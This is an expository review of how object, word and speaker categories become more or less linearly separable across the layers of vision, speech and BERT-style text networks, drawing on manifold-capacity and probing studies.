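In networks trained to recognize objects in photographs, the categories become easier to separate from layer to layer, with most of the gain near the end. The main evidence is still the 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, who measured manifold capacity across the layers of several convolutional networks. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. VGG-16 (2014) has twice as many layers of the same kinds. ResNet-50 (2015) is much deeper and has skip connections. All of them had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled pictures.

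### Photographs and distorted copies

Cohen and colleagues built two kinds of manifold. The first, which they call a point cloud, consists of photographs of different objects in one ImageNet category. Each measurement covered 50 categories, and they repeated it with five different sets of 50. A "full class" cloud contained all the photographs in a category, roughly 1,000. A "top 10%" cloud contained only the tenth that a trained AlexNet most confidently assigned to the correct category. AlexNet's capacity for the top 10% clouds is somewhat inflated because AlexNet itself selected the photographs.

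The second kind, the smooth manifold, comes from a single photograph of 64 by 64 pixels. Cohen and colleagues shifted or slanted the photograph horizontally, vertically or both, moving the corners of the object by up to 16 pixels. They used 64 or 128 photographs at a time, each from a different category. These manifolds test whether a network tolerates changes in the position and shape of one picture, but not whether it groups different dogs together.

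At each layer, Cohen and colleagues recorded the same 4,096 randomly chosen units for all the images. The last layer they measured feeds the network's final classifier.

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category, so the point clouds must have consisted mainly of training photographs. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) removes the worry that the results depend on this, because it used 50 test photographs from each of 50 categories. In every version of ResNet-50 that they analysed layer by layer, capacity again rose with depth and was highest just before the final classifier.

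### Where capacity rises

In AlexNet, capacity rose about tenfold from the raw pixels to the last layers. It started at about 2/M, the value for structureless data with M samples per category, and most of the increase came after the last block of convolutional layers. VGG-16 showed the same pattern but ended with a higher capacity. The residual networks ended higher still, and their capacity rose even later. The three kinds of network rank in the same order by accuracy on ImageNet. Full-class clouds had a lower capacity than top 10% clouds, as expected from their greater size and variety, but they improved by a larger factor relative to 2/M.

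Linear probes give similar results in very deep networks. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a probe's accuracy on 300 ImageNet categories peaked only at the end of ResNet-152.

The geometry of AlexNet's top 10% clouds changed as follows:

| | Early layers | Last layer | Structureless data (100 samples per category) |
|---|---|---|---|
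| Manifold dimension | above 80 | about 20 | about 73 |
| Manifold radius | above 1.4 (pixels) | 0.8 | 1.46 |

At the pixel level, a linear readout separates photographs grouped by category barely better than photographs grouped at random.

The late jump in capacity partly reflects how capacity is defined. With a radius of 1.4 and the approximation α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D, halving the dimension from 80 to 40 raises capacity from 0.019 to 0.038, and halving it again raises capacity to 0.076. Both halvings double capacity, so the second adds twice as much as the first. But the first halving reduces the number of dimensions needed per category by more, about 26 compared with 13. Cohen and colleagues also warn against concluding that the early layers are unimportant, because capacity depends on several properties that improve gradually.

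Capacity is also measured per unit, and early layers have many more units than late ones. In the common PyTorch version of AlexNet, the first convolutional layer has 193,600 units and the last hidden layer has 4,096. If capacity doesn't depend on how many units are counted, the first layer, with a capacity of 0.019, could separate about 3,700 categories of 100 photographs each. The last layer, with a capacity of about 0.13, could separate only about 520. Depth increases the number of categories that a readout can separate with a given number of units.

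### Untrained networks and shuffled photographs

Two control experiments narrow down the cause of the rise. In the first, Cohen and colleagues passed the same photographs through an AlexNet with random weights. Capacity, dimension and radius barely improved from layer to layer, so the architecture's convolutions, ReLU steps and pooling account for only a small part of the rise on their own.

In the second control, Cohen and colleagues kept the trained network but shuffled the photographs among the 50 categories. The capacity of these random groups stayed constant across the layers, close to the capacity of the true categories at the pixels. The later layers therefore do not make arbitrary sets of images easier to separate. The shuffled groups also show how much capacity comes just from having a limited number of samples.

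The controls show that the improvement depends on trained weights and on grouping photographs from the same category. They do not show whether a network must have learned a category's label for that category to become more separable. Networks trained without any labels provide better evidence on that question.

### Dimension, radius and correlation

Most of AlexNet's gain in capacity comes from the fall in dimension. According to the approximation above, reducing the dimension from 80 to 20 raises capacity fourfold, while reducing the radius from 1.4 to 0.8 raises it only 1.7-fold.

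Cohen and colleagues tested this by replacing each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension. The balls had nearly the same capacity as the real manifolds, so radius and dimension capture most of what matters about the manifolds' shape for capacity. They then gave the balls each layer's measured dimension but kept the radius at its pixel value. These balls reached 90 percent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 percent in the last ones. The approximation gives a similar figure for the last layer, 59 percent. When they instead changed the radius and kept the dimension at its pixel value, capacity improved only a little.

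However, the dimension of both point clouds and smooth manifolds rises in the middle layers before it drops. The rise also appears in the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share a cloud's variance and does not use anchor points. A network that untangles categories overall can therefore still raise their dimension in some layers. The radius of the point clouds, by contrast, shrinks at a roughly even pace from the pixels to the last layer.

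The correlation between manifold centers also fell along AlexNet's layers, for both point clouds and smooth manifolds. In the untrained network it fell only at the first convolutional layer, and only for smooth manifolds, so training is mostly responsible. To test whether the correlation affects capacity, Cohen and colleagues moved the manifolds to random positions without changing their shapes. Capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the centers had been most strongly correlated. When they instead enlarged every manifold around its center, capacity fell. These experiments show which geometric properties determine capacity, but they don't show whether changing those properties would change the network's answers, because the altered representations were never fed back into the network.

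Different manifolds also came to vary in less similar directions after the first layers, though Cohen and colleagues found that this had little effect on capacity. DiCarlo and Cox contrasted two kinds of untangling, in which a network either collapses each object's manifold or lines the manifolds up so that pose remains easy to read. Falling alignment is not what one would expect from the second kind. As Cohen and colleagues point out, these networks were trained only to name objects, which does not require keeping pose easy to read.

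### What single operations do

Cohen and colleagues also compared the manifolds immediately before and after each operation in AlexNet and VGG-16, and across whole blocks of operations.

| Operation or block | Radius | Dimension | Center correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | usually falls | usually rises | usually falls |
| Max pooling | falls | falls | usually rises |
| Convolution alone, or fully connected step alone | no clear pattern | no clear pattern | no clear pattern |
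| Convolutions with ReLU, ending in max pooling | tends to fall | tends to fall | falls |
| Fully connected step with ReLU | falls | falls | may rise |
| Skip module in ResNet-50 | falls | falls | falls |

A small example shows how ReLU can add dimensions. Suppose two units have activations t and −t, and t varies from −1 to 1 within a category. The points form a line segment, which has one dimension. After ReLU, the first unit is active only when t is positive, and the second only when t is negative. The points now form two segments that meet at a right angle, so they span two dimensions.

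Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of the image. If the edge of an ear moves by a pixel within a patch, the output may stay the same, so the manifold shrinks. But pooling also blurs details that distinguish the categories' averages, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this kind of spatial averaging makes the manifolds' centers more correlated.

These opposite effects could plausibly explain the temporary rise in dimension. In parts of both AlexNet and VGG-16, several convolutions with ReLU follow one another without pooling. Each ReLU step there tends to add dimensions, and nothing removes them until the next pooling step.

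An untrained network contains the same operations, but they make object categories almost no more separable. A convolution's weights determine which differences between images the following ReLU and pooling steps can remove. With random weights, these steps are about as likely to remove a difference between a dog and a cat as a difference between two dogs. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the conflicting effects of single operations add up to a net improvement only after training. This is a reasonable reading of the untrained control, but the operation-by-operation results come from trained networks, so they cannot show which steps fail to improve separability in an untrained one.

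### Shifted and slanted pictures

The capacity for smooth manifolds also rose most in the last layers. Capacity grew more from pixels to the last layer when Cohen and colleagues distorted the pictures more, and it grew almost a hundredfold for the strongest distortions.

The geometry behind this gain differs from that of the point clouds. When the pictures were only shifted, the dimension of their manifolds dropped sharply right after the pixel layer. A convolutional layer handles changes of position well because it applies the same filters everywhere. The radius of smooth manifolds fell at the first layer and again in the fully connected layers, but changed little in between. Cohen and colleagues infer that local processing in the first layer deals with most of the shifting and slanting. The differences between photographs of separate dogs are harder to remove and require the more complex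 features of many later layers.

For moderate distortions, up to a radius of about 1, the manifold that combined horizontal and vertical changes had a dimension equal to the sum of the dimensions for the two separate changes. Its radius was about the same as theirs. For larger distortions, the dimension exceeded the sum. In that range, the effect of moving a picture far to the right depends on how far up or down it has already moved.

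### Checks on the estimates

Most of these numbers are estimates from the anchor-point theory. Cohen and colleagues found that, for both kinds of manifold, the estimates agreed well with simulated capacities at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Dapello and colleagues found the same for ResNet-50, although the theory tended to overestimate capacity slightly as the categories became more separable. The late rise may therefore look a little steeper than it is. Wakhloo and colleagues found that the error can be larger when manifolds are strongly correlated.

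The theory predicts that capacity does not depend on the choice of 4,096 units and 50 categories, because the number of separable categories grows in proportion to the number of units. In real layers, capacity depended somewhat on the number of categories but leveled off at around 50. Radius and dimension hardly changed once the sample included more than several hundred units, so a random sample of units is enough to compare layers of very different sizes. The proportionality is less certain for a complete early layer with hundreds of thousands of units, so the estimate of 3,700 categories for AlexNet's first layer is rough.

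### Noise and adversarial images

A network that separates clean photographs can fail on nearly identical ones. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image, calculated from the network's own weights to make the network give a wrong answer. Dapello and colleagues studied how these perturbations affect the manifolds in three main types of network. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the second was a ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The third, VOneResNet-50, begins with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex and adds random noise to that model's output, similar to the noise in real neurons' responses.

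Even perturbations of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel widened the category manifolds and made their centers more correlated, both of which lower capacity. The manifolds widened fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the noisy one and least in the adversarially trained one. Across networks and perturbation strengths, capacity at the last layer before classification predicted the network's accuracy.

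To see how the two defenses work, Dapello and colleagues perturbed each of 100 photographs in 50 ways, making one manifold per photograph. These manifolds kept roughly the same width across the layers of the adversarially trained network. They widened in the noisy network, as they did in the ordinary one, so the noisy network must get its robustness in another way.

In a network without noise, an unperturbed photograph always gives the same point, and the capacity for such points is 2. In VOneResNet-50, noise spreads each photograph into a cloud, and capacity for these clouds was only 0.13 just after the noise was added and 0.91 at the last layer. A weak perturbation hardly lowered capacity further because the perturbed responses fell within the range that noise already produced. Dapello and colleagues confirmed this overlap by training linear classifiers to distinguish responses to perturbed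 and unperturbed versions of the same image. The classifiers failed more often when the perturbation was weaker.

The overlap came with drawbacks in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, where more noise widened the category manifolds, lowered their capacity and reduced accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on perturbed images was highest at an intermediate level of noise. A network can therefore have lower capacity on clean images and still perform better under attack. Dapello and colleagues found largely the same geometry in networks that recognize spoken words when they added noise to a simulated inner ear.

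### Networks trained without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on images without category labels, for example by learning to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared seven self-supervised versions of ResNet-50 with three trained with labels. All ten networks processed images of 64 three-dimensional objects, which varied in size, position and orientation and were superimposed on background images.

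In both the supervised and self-supervised networks, capacity rose along the layers while radius and dimension fell, so untangling does not require labels. Labels do seem to increase it, since the self-supervised networks had larger manifolds and lower capacities in the later layers. Part of this difference may arise because the self-supervised networks were also less accurate on ImageNet (64 to 75 percent, compared with 76 to 79 percent), and a less accurate network would probably have a lower capacity anyway.

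The self-supervised networks kept the manifolds of different objects better aligned than the networks trained with labels did, which is closer to the second kind of untangling that DiCarlo and Cox described. A linear readout of a property such as size or position, fitted to one object, worked better for another object when their manifolds were better aligned. In recordings from macaque IT, the last visual area measured, manifold capacity, radius and dimension were closer to those of the self-supervised networks than to those of the networks trained with labels.

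Kuoch and colleagues found that the center correlation rose along the layers in both groups, which contradicts the earlier finding by Cohen and colleagues that it fell, including in ResNet-50. The images may explain the difference, because the 64 objects belong to eight broader groups, and a network that moves related objects closer together would make their centers more correlated. Neither study tested this, so a falling center correlation is less well established than the changes in radius and dimension.

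Categories may also move apart without becoming flatter, at least in networks that reconstruct images. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, examined a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers in its latent layer and then rebuilds the image from them. They moved, turned and resized simple shapes and photographed objects in small, regular steps, which let them measure curvature accurately. The average distance between categories grew toward the latent layer. But the manifolds also became more curved in deeper layers, and different parts of the same manifold came closer to touching. This is the opposite of the untangling hypothesis, in which manifolds become smooth, flat sheets. The study did not measure linear separability, so it is unknown whether the greater distance made the categories easier to separate despite the greater curvature.

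### Vision transformers

Most layer-by-layer measurements of capacity in image networks still come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The evidence about their layers is less complete and comes mostly from linear probes.

Several results point to the same late peak. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes to recognize textures from an early, a middle and a deep layer of convolutional networks and transformers. Accuracy was highest in the deep layer for every model except iGPT, where it was highest in the middle layer. The study attributes the exception to iGPT's training as an autoencoder. A model that must output pixels is likely to represent categories less clearly in its final layers, so the late peak seems to depend on the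 training task as well as on depth. The study probed only three layers per model, so it cannot locate the peak more precisely.

In DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, the best layer also depends on the property being decoded. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) found that the orientation of surfaces was easiest to decode at layer 18, their distance from the camera at layer 21, and the category of the object at each point of the image at layer 24.

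Training may affect early layers differently in transformers than in convolutional networks. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) repeatedly trained linear classifiers on the blocks of EffVit, a transformer, while the network was learning. The accuracy of classifiers on the early blocks rose and then declined in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks. According to the study, separability in convolutional networks increases throughout training. It suggests that the difference arises because a transformer must learn to concentrate on neighboring parts of an image, which a convolutional network does by design. It does not test this explanation directly.

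The best evidence on manifold geometry in transformers covers only the last layer before classification. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou and colleagues applied GLUE to ImageNet models that come with two sets of weights, an older set and a more accurate newer one. The effective dimension of the categories was between 6.5 and 9.9 in three vision transformers, and between 8.6 and 13.1 in the convolutional networks for which they list values. Transformers therefore end with category manifolds at least as compact as those of convolutional networks. In all three transformers, the dimension was lower with the more accurate weights. The largest drop was in ViT-L, from 9.6 to 6.5, as accuracy rose from 85 to 88 percent. These values are not comparable with AlexNet's 20, because GLUE calculates dimension differently.

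It is less clear how transformers form such compact manifolds. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) assigned a concept to each unit according to what activates it. They found that the concepts become more complex and more numerous with depth, which is consistent with categories forming gradually. But a layer can have units that respond to "dog" while its dog and cat manifolds still overlap. Finding where in a transformer the manifolds become separable would require measuring manifold capacity layer by layer, as has been done for AlexNet.

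## What happens to words and speakers in speech networks?

Every recording of speech belongs to several categories at once. A clip of a woman saying "water" is a point in both the manifold for that word and the manifold for her voice. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, the first study to measure manifold capacity in networks that process sound, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2019) grouped recordings by word and by speaker and compared how each grouping changed across a network's layers. In networks trained to recognize speech, words became easier to separate in deeper layers and speakers became harder to separate. In a network trained to recognize speakers, speakers became easier to separate and words became harder.

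### The networks and the recordings

One of the networks was convolutional and received two seconds of sound as an image of frequencies over time. It had five convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. Stephenson and colleagues trained one version to identify the word in the middle of the clip, out of 793 words, and another to identify the speaker, out of 433 people. On test clips, the word version was wrong 22.7 percent of the time and the speaker version 1 percent.

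The other network, Deep Speech 2, has two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers that process the sequence forward and backward. It learned to transcribe speech into characters from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. It never received labels for whole words, though the transcripts spell them out. On new recordings, it got 12 percent of the words wrong when the speech was clear and 22.7 percent when it was harder to follow.

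The manifolds came from recordings the networks had not been trained on. These included recordings from LibriSpeech, the WSJ corpus of newspaper texts read aloud, and TIMIT, a collection of short sentences with every phoneme (speech sound) marked.

| Network | Each manifold is | Recordings | Manifolds | Samples in each (M) | Floor (2/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | one word, said by different speakers | WSJ | 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
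| Convolutional | one speaker, saying different words | WSJ | 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Deep Speech 2 | one word, said by different speakers | LibriSpeech | 50 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Deep Speech 2 | one speaker, in different utterances | LibriSpeech | 50 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Deep Speech 2 | one character | TIMIT | 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Deep Speech 2 | one phoneme | TIMIT | 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Deep Speech 2 | one word | TIMIT | 23 | 20 | 0.1 |
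| Deep Speech 2 | one part of speech, such as nouns | TIMIT | 22 | 50 | 0.04 |

Some of the TIMIT numbers are uncertain. The paper's supplement lists 59 phonemes instead of 50 and gives 50 samples per word instead of 20. The count of 50 characters is also puzzling, since Deep Speech 2 has only 29 output symbols.

Each word was in the middle of a two-second clip, or a one-second clip for TIMIT, so neighboring words were usually audible too. At every layer, Stephenson and colleagues projected the activations for the whole clip onto 5,000 random directions and calculated the capacity from these projections. They then divided this capacity by 2/M, the capacity of structureless data, which they treat as a lower bound.

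### Words become separable without word labels

Word capacity rose with depth in both networks. In the convolutional network it rose most sharply in the last layer, while in Deep Speech 2 it rose more modestly, ending at about 1.4 times the floor for structureless data. With 20 samples per word, that is a capacity of 0.14, or about 7 dimensions per word, compared with 10 at the floor.

That gain is small compared with the roughly tenfold rise that Cohen and colleagues found for photographs in AlexNet. The comparison is rough, because a ratio to the floor can rise further when each category has more samples. Still, the words in Deep Speech 2 remain far from compact when all the activations for a clip count equally.

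The controls show that the architecture and the acoustics of the words cannot explain the rise in word capacity without training. Capacity did not increase across the layers of either network when its weights were random, and it stayed close to the floor when Stephenson and colleagues shuffled the clips' labels. The convolutional network trained on speakers did not untangle words either, and in its last layers they were more tangled than in the untrained network.

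The geometry in speech networks resembles that in image networks. The radius and dimension of word manifolds shrank in the later layers. In untrained networks, the centers of different word manifolds became more correlated with each other in deeper layers, and training greatly reduced this correlation.

In Deep Speech 2, characters, phonemes and parts of speech also became somewhat more separable. Phoneme capacity began to rise only after the second convolutional layer. In the final layers, words were far more separable than phonemes, and word manifolds had a much lower dimension than phoneme or part-of-speech manifolds. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that a network has to abstract away from individual sounds and letters to spell words correctly, for example when a letter is silent.

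Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gap between words and phonemes. A phoneme fills much less of a one-second clip than a word does, so projections of the whole clip contain a larger share of unrelated sound. Ten of the 23 TIMIT words, including "greasy" and "oily", occur in two sentences that every speaker in the collection reads aloud, so clips of each of these words mostly have the same neighboring words, which makes the manifolds more compact. The number of samples cannot explain the gap, because if words had only 20 samples each, their ratio to the floor had less room to rise than that of phonemes.

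### How speakers become tangled

In the convolutional network trained on words, speaker manifold capacity fell fairly evenly across layers and ended below that of the untrained network. In Deep Speech 2, it stayed level or rose slightly in the convolutional layers and dropped only in the recurrent ones. The change depends on the task, since speaker manifold capacity rose in the later layers when the convolutional network was trained to recognize speakers instead.

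Training on words raised the dimension of the speaker manifolds but left their radius unchanged. It also made their centers less correlated, which by itself would have raised capacity, so the higher dimension must account for the loss of capacity. For example, if speaker manifolds of 50 samples have a radius of 1.4 and their dimension rises from 25 to 36, the approximation α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D gives a drop in capacity from 0.060 to 0.042, or from 1.5 times the floor to almost exactly the floor.

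One likely reason for the rising dimension is that each speaker manifold contains many different words. As the network moves those words in different directions, it also spreads each speaker's clips over more directions. Untangling words could therefore tangle speakers without a separate step that removes the sound of the voice. Stephenson and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results from a network trained on both tasks at once. Word and speaker manifolds both became more separable in that network, though much less than in networks trained on one task.

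The loss of speaker separability also appears when it is measured with a linear classifier instead of manifold capacity. Stephenson and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the samples from each layer of Deep Speech 2 and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. Its accuracy followed the same trends as capacity for both words and speakers.

### Separability from moment to moment

Because speech unfolds over time, a word may be easy to separate at one moment and not at another. Stephenson and colleagues also measured capacity at each time step of Deep Speech 2, using only the activations at that step. Long before and long after the word, capacity was at the floor. Near the word, the radius and dimension of the manifolds shrank and capacity rose to a peak of about 0.36, or 3.6 times the floor. At that peak, each word takes up fewer than 3 dimensions, compared with about 7 when the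 measurement covers the whole clip.

The peak did not fall exactly in the middle of the word. Deep Speech 2 learns with connectionist temporal classification, which rewards the right sequence of characters but does not specify when each one should appear, so the network can produce a character somewhat before or after its sound.

Stephenson and colleagues take the difference between 3.6 and 1.4 as a sign that sequential processing itself helps form compact representations. But much of the difference could arise because projections of a whole clip mix the few steps that represent the word with many that represent its neighbors. A comparison with the untrained network is better evidence that the recurrent layers contribute. In the untrained network, capacity was also slightly higher near the word, but it did not increase from layer to layer as it did after training.

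The benefit of the surrounding words is less clear. When Stephenson and colleagues cut the clips shorter on both sides of the word, capacity at the middle step changed only slightly, and only in the last two layers. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) later extended the measurement over time to language models as they reason.

### Changes during training

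In the convolutional network, capacity, radius, dimension and center correlation approached their final values within the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. Deep Speech 2 followed similar trends. In both networks, the word error rate fell as word capacity rose in the last nonlinear layer. Almost any measure that changes steadily during training would have such a relationship with the error rate, so this does not show that greater capacity caused the improvement.

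During training, the dimension of each word's manifold decreased while the dimension of the whole data cloud increased. Stephenson and colleagues found this increase with both the participation ratio and the number of directions that account for 90 percent of the variance. The two trends are compatible because a network can compress each word while moving different words in different directions.

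### Phonemes and words in newer models

Most newer speech models are transformers, and many learn from audio without transcripts. Two common ones, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, first turn sound into a series of frames 20 milliseconds apart. Training hides some frames, and the model has to identify them from the rest. Wav2vec 2.0 picks the right sound unit from a set of alternatives, and the units change as it learns. HuBERT instead predicts which of several hundred fixed clusters a hidden frame belongs to. Its standard training has two stages. The first uses clusters computed from simple acoustic measurements, and the second trains a new model from scratch with clusters computed from the first model's sixth layer.

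Recent studies of these models use linear probes and related measures instead of manifold capacity. They can therefore show whether phonemes, words and speakers become easier to read out, but not whether the radius and dimension of their manifolds change as they did in Deep Speech 2.

In these studies, linear readouts of phonemes and words work best in the middle or upper layers. Results in the last layers depend on what the model has to predict. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of activations that correlate most strongly with the labels. In first-stage HuBERT, the score for word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level. In second-stage HuBERT, it reached 0.66 in layer 9 and declined much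 less afterward.

The difference came from the targets rather than the form of the task or the amount of training. When Huo and Dunbar gave HuBERT the multiple-choice task of wav2vec 2.0, the results hardly changed. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both HuBERT stages combined still resembled HuBERT after its first stage.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift for phonemes. They trained probes to identify 38 phonemes and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in the top three layers, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in the bottom three. The best layer changed from the fifth to the ninth. These probes had a hidden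 layer, but linear probes gave the same best layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the score was 0.83 in layer 8 and only 0.69 in the last layer.

The same division appears in Dutch. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and measured how tightly each category clusters after a linear projection chosen to separate the categories. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-stage HuBERT, clustering peaked at an earlier layer for phonemes than for syllables, and later still for words, at layer 7, then dropped in the last layers. In second-stage HuBERT, phonemes, syllables and words stayed well clustered through the last layer. All the test recordings came from one speaker, so these results do not show whether clips of a word by different speakers also cluster together.

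Deep Speech 2 fits this pattern because its last layer has to produce characters, and information about words is useful for that. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 have to predict units of sound, much as the last layers of the image model iGPT have to predict pixels.

A smooth path through a speech network's representation space does not imply that phonemes are separable, so it is weaker evidence of untangling than it seems. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, measured how sharply a recording's path turns from one frame to the next. In HuBERT and the related WavLM, the average turn shrank from about 1.4 radians in the early layers to 1.2 in the deep ones, and phonemes were easiest to decode around the transition, in layers 7 and 8. They conclude that the models flatten their representations to make them linearly separable. But the path turned least in the raw spectrogram, and the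 average turn was also low in an untrained HuBERT, at about 1.16 radians.

### Speakers in newer models

The loss of speaker information is less general than the gain for words. The closest modern counterpart to the contrast between word and speaker training comes from Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*. They compared wav2vec 2.0 after self-supervised training with two versions that had received further training, one to transcribe speech and one to identify speakers. Their linear probes worked on single frames:

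| Version of wav2vec 2.0 | Phonemes | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised only | improve up to the middle layers, then drop at the end | improve toward the last layers, with a dip in the middle |
| Further trained to transcribe | improve, then stay high | decline toward the last layers |
| Further trained to identify speakers | improve up to the middle layers, then drop more steeply | improve toward the last layers |

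The results from the two retrained versions confirm that the task determines which categories stay easy to separate. But the probe still identified speakers better than chance, even in the last layers of the transcribing version. Shen and colleagues then reversed the probe and predicted the activations from the speaker's identity, the phonemes and other properties of the recording. Leaving out the speaker's identity hardly worsened the prediction in the transcribing version, but it made the activations almost unpredictable in the top layers of the speaker version. A speaker's identity can therefore remain decodable when it accounts for very little of the variation in a layer. Speaker manifolds could then have a capacity close to the floor even though the layer still contains information about the speaker.

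The evidence on speaker identity conflicts for models trained only on unlabeled audio. Huo and Dunbar found that speaker identity correlated most strongly with the last layers of first-stage HuBERT, and that this correlation dropped in the second stage and again in a third. They also found that wav2vec 2.0 behaved like first-stage HuBERT, but Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that speakers became harder to decode with depth in wav2vec 2.0.

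The best layer for distinguishing speakers also varies with model size. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained small nonlinear probes on 11 models. The best layer was the third of 12 in the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and the nineteenth of 24 in the larger one. In several large models, accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered later. The studies differ in their recordings, their probes and whether they average a recording over time, and it is unclear which of these differences causes their results to disagree.

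Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, also retains some information about the speaker. In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues trained linear probes on 24 speech encoders, including 12 versions of Whisper. In the Whisper models, the speaker's gender was easiest to decode 28 to 41 percent of the way through the encoder, and accent 58 to 75 percent of the way. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), accuracy in decoding gender rose from 55.5 percent at the input to 94.6 percent at layer 25 of Whisper's encoder. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports a similar rise for seven speaking styles, from about 51 to 83 percent.

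The results for phonemes in Whisper are harder to interpret, because Roll and colleagues found the best layer anywhere from 25 to 80 percent of the way through the network, depending on the version. Their phoneme probes also worked best at or near the first layer of the larger HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models, whereas other studies found peaks in the middle or upper layers of the smaller versions.

A model can lose a speaker's identity while keeping much coarser distinctions, such as gender and speaking style. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) observed this in Gemma-4-12B, a language model that receives audio directly, without a separate speech encoder. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, they trained linear probes on the input representation and all 48 layers. The probe for speaker identity was 99.7 percent accurate at layer 6, but only 1.6 percent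 at layer 24 and 0.4 percent at the last layer, where chance was 0.2 percent. Accuracy for gender stayed close to its peak through layer 33.

Phonemes also became hard to decode in Gemma's deeper layers. The F1 score for 57 speech sounds peaked at 0.65 in layer 11 and fell to 0.08 by the last layer. Rahul and colleagues tested whether a probe could find where words begin, but not whether it could identify the words. It is therefore unknown whether words in Gemma become more separable in the layers where speakers and phonemes become harder to decode, as words do in the recurrent layers of Deep Speech 2.

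## What happens to words and grammatical categories in BERT-style models?

A speech network must identify words from sound, whereas a text network receives them as input. Whether words become easier to separate in a text network therefore depends on whether they are masked in the input. Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, measured manifold capacity across the layers of five text transformers. Words and grammatical categories became more separable with depth when the network had to predict a masked word, but when the word was visible, they started out highly separable and became less so.

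### The models and the categories

Four of the five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) learn by filling gaps in text. BERT's original training procedure selects 15 percent of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces 80 percent of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10 percent with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. The network then predicts the original token at every selected position from the words on both sides.

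The common version of BERT has 12 layers, with 768 units for each token. RoBERTa has nearly the same design but was trained for longer on more text. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, and DistilBERT is a six-layer network trained to imitate BERT. The first GPT processes text from left to right and predicts the next token, so it has no masked positions.

The speech measurements mostly covered a whole clip, but Mamou and colleagues recorded only the representation at the position of one word. They grouped these representations in five ways:

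- by word, with 80 different words
- by part of speech, with 33 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb
- by semantic tag, with 61 labels for what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence
- by type of named entity, such as person or place
- by dependency depth, the number of grammatical links between a word and the main word of its sentence

Each manifold had 50 samples, so structureless data would have a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04.

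### A hidden word and a visible one

At BERT's input, a token's representation is essentially the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Every unmasked "milk" has the same token vector, so the manifold for "milk" is a small cloud whose points differ only in their position vectors. Eighty such clouds, each with a different center, are easy to separate. Each layer then mixes in information from the rest of the sentence. In "She poured the milk into a glass", that information comes from "poured" and "glass", and in "Milk prices fell again" it comes from "prices" and "fell". The representations of "milk" therefore move apart, and their manifold grows.

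When a word is masked, as in "She poured the ___ into a glass", the token vector at the gap is the mask symbol's, whichever word is missing, so the manifolds for "milk" and "water" overlap at the input. If the two words are missing from the same position in two sentences, their manifolds share a point, and no hyperplane can separate them. Later layers add information from the other words in the sentence. "The" makes a noun likely, and "poured" and "glass" suggest a liquid.

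Mamou and colleagues found that capacity rose with depth at masked positions, while the manifolds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centers fell. At visible words, capacity fell with depth and the other three measures rose.

The two cases involve the same trained network and the same categories, and differ only in the symbol at one position. Categories become more separable across the layers when the network has to infer them, and less separable when the input already supplies them. Depth alone therefore does not untangle categories, although the results for images might suggest that it does.

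The rest of the sentence also limits how well the model can identify a masked word. "Water" and "juice" fit the example as well as "milk" does, so no layer can reliably tell which one was masked. The part of speech is easier to identify because nearly every word that fits is a noun.

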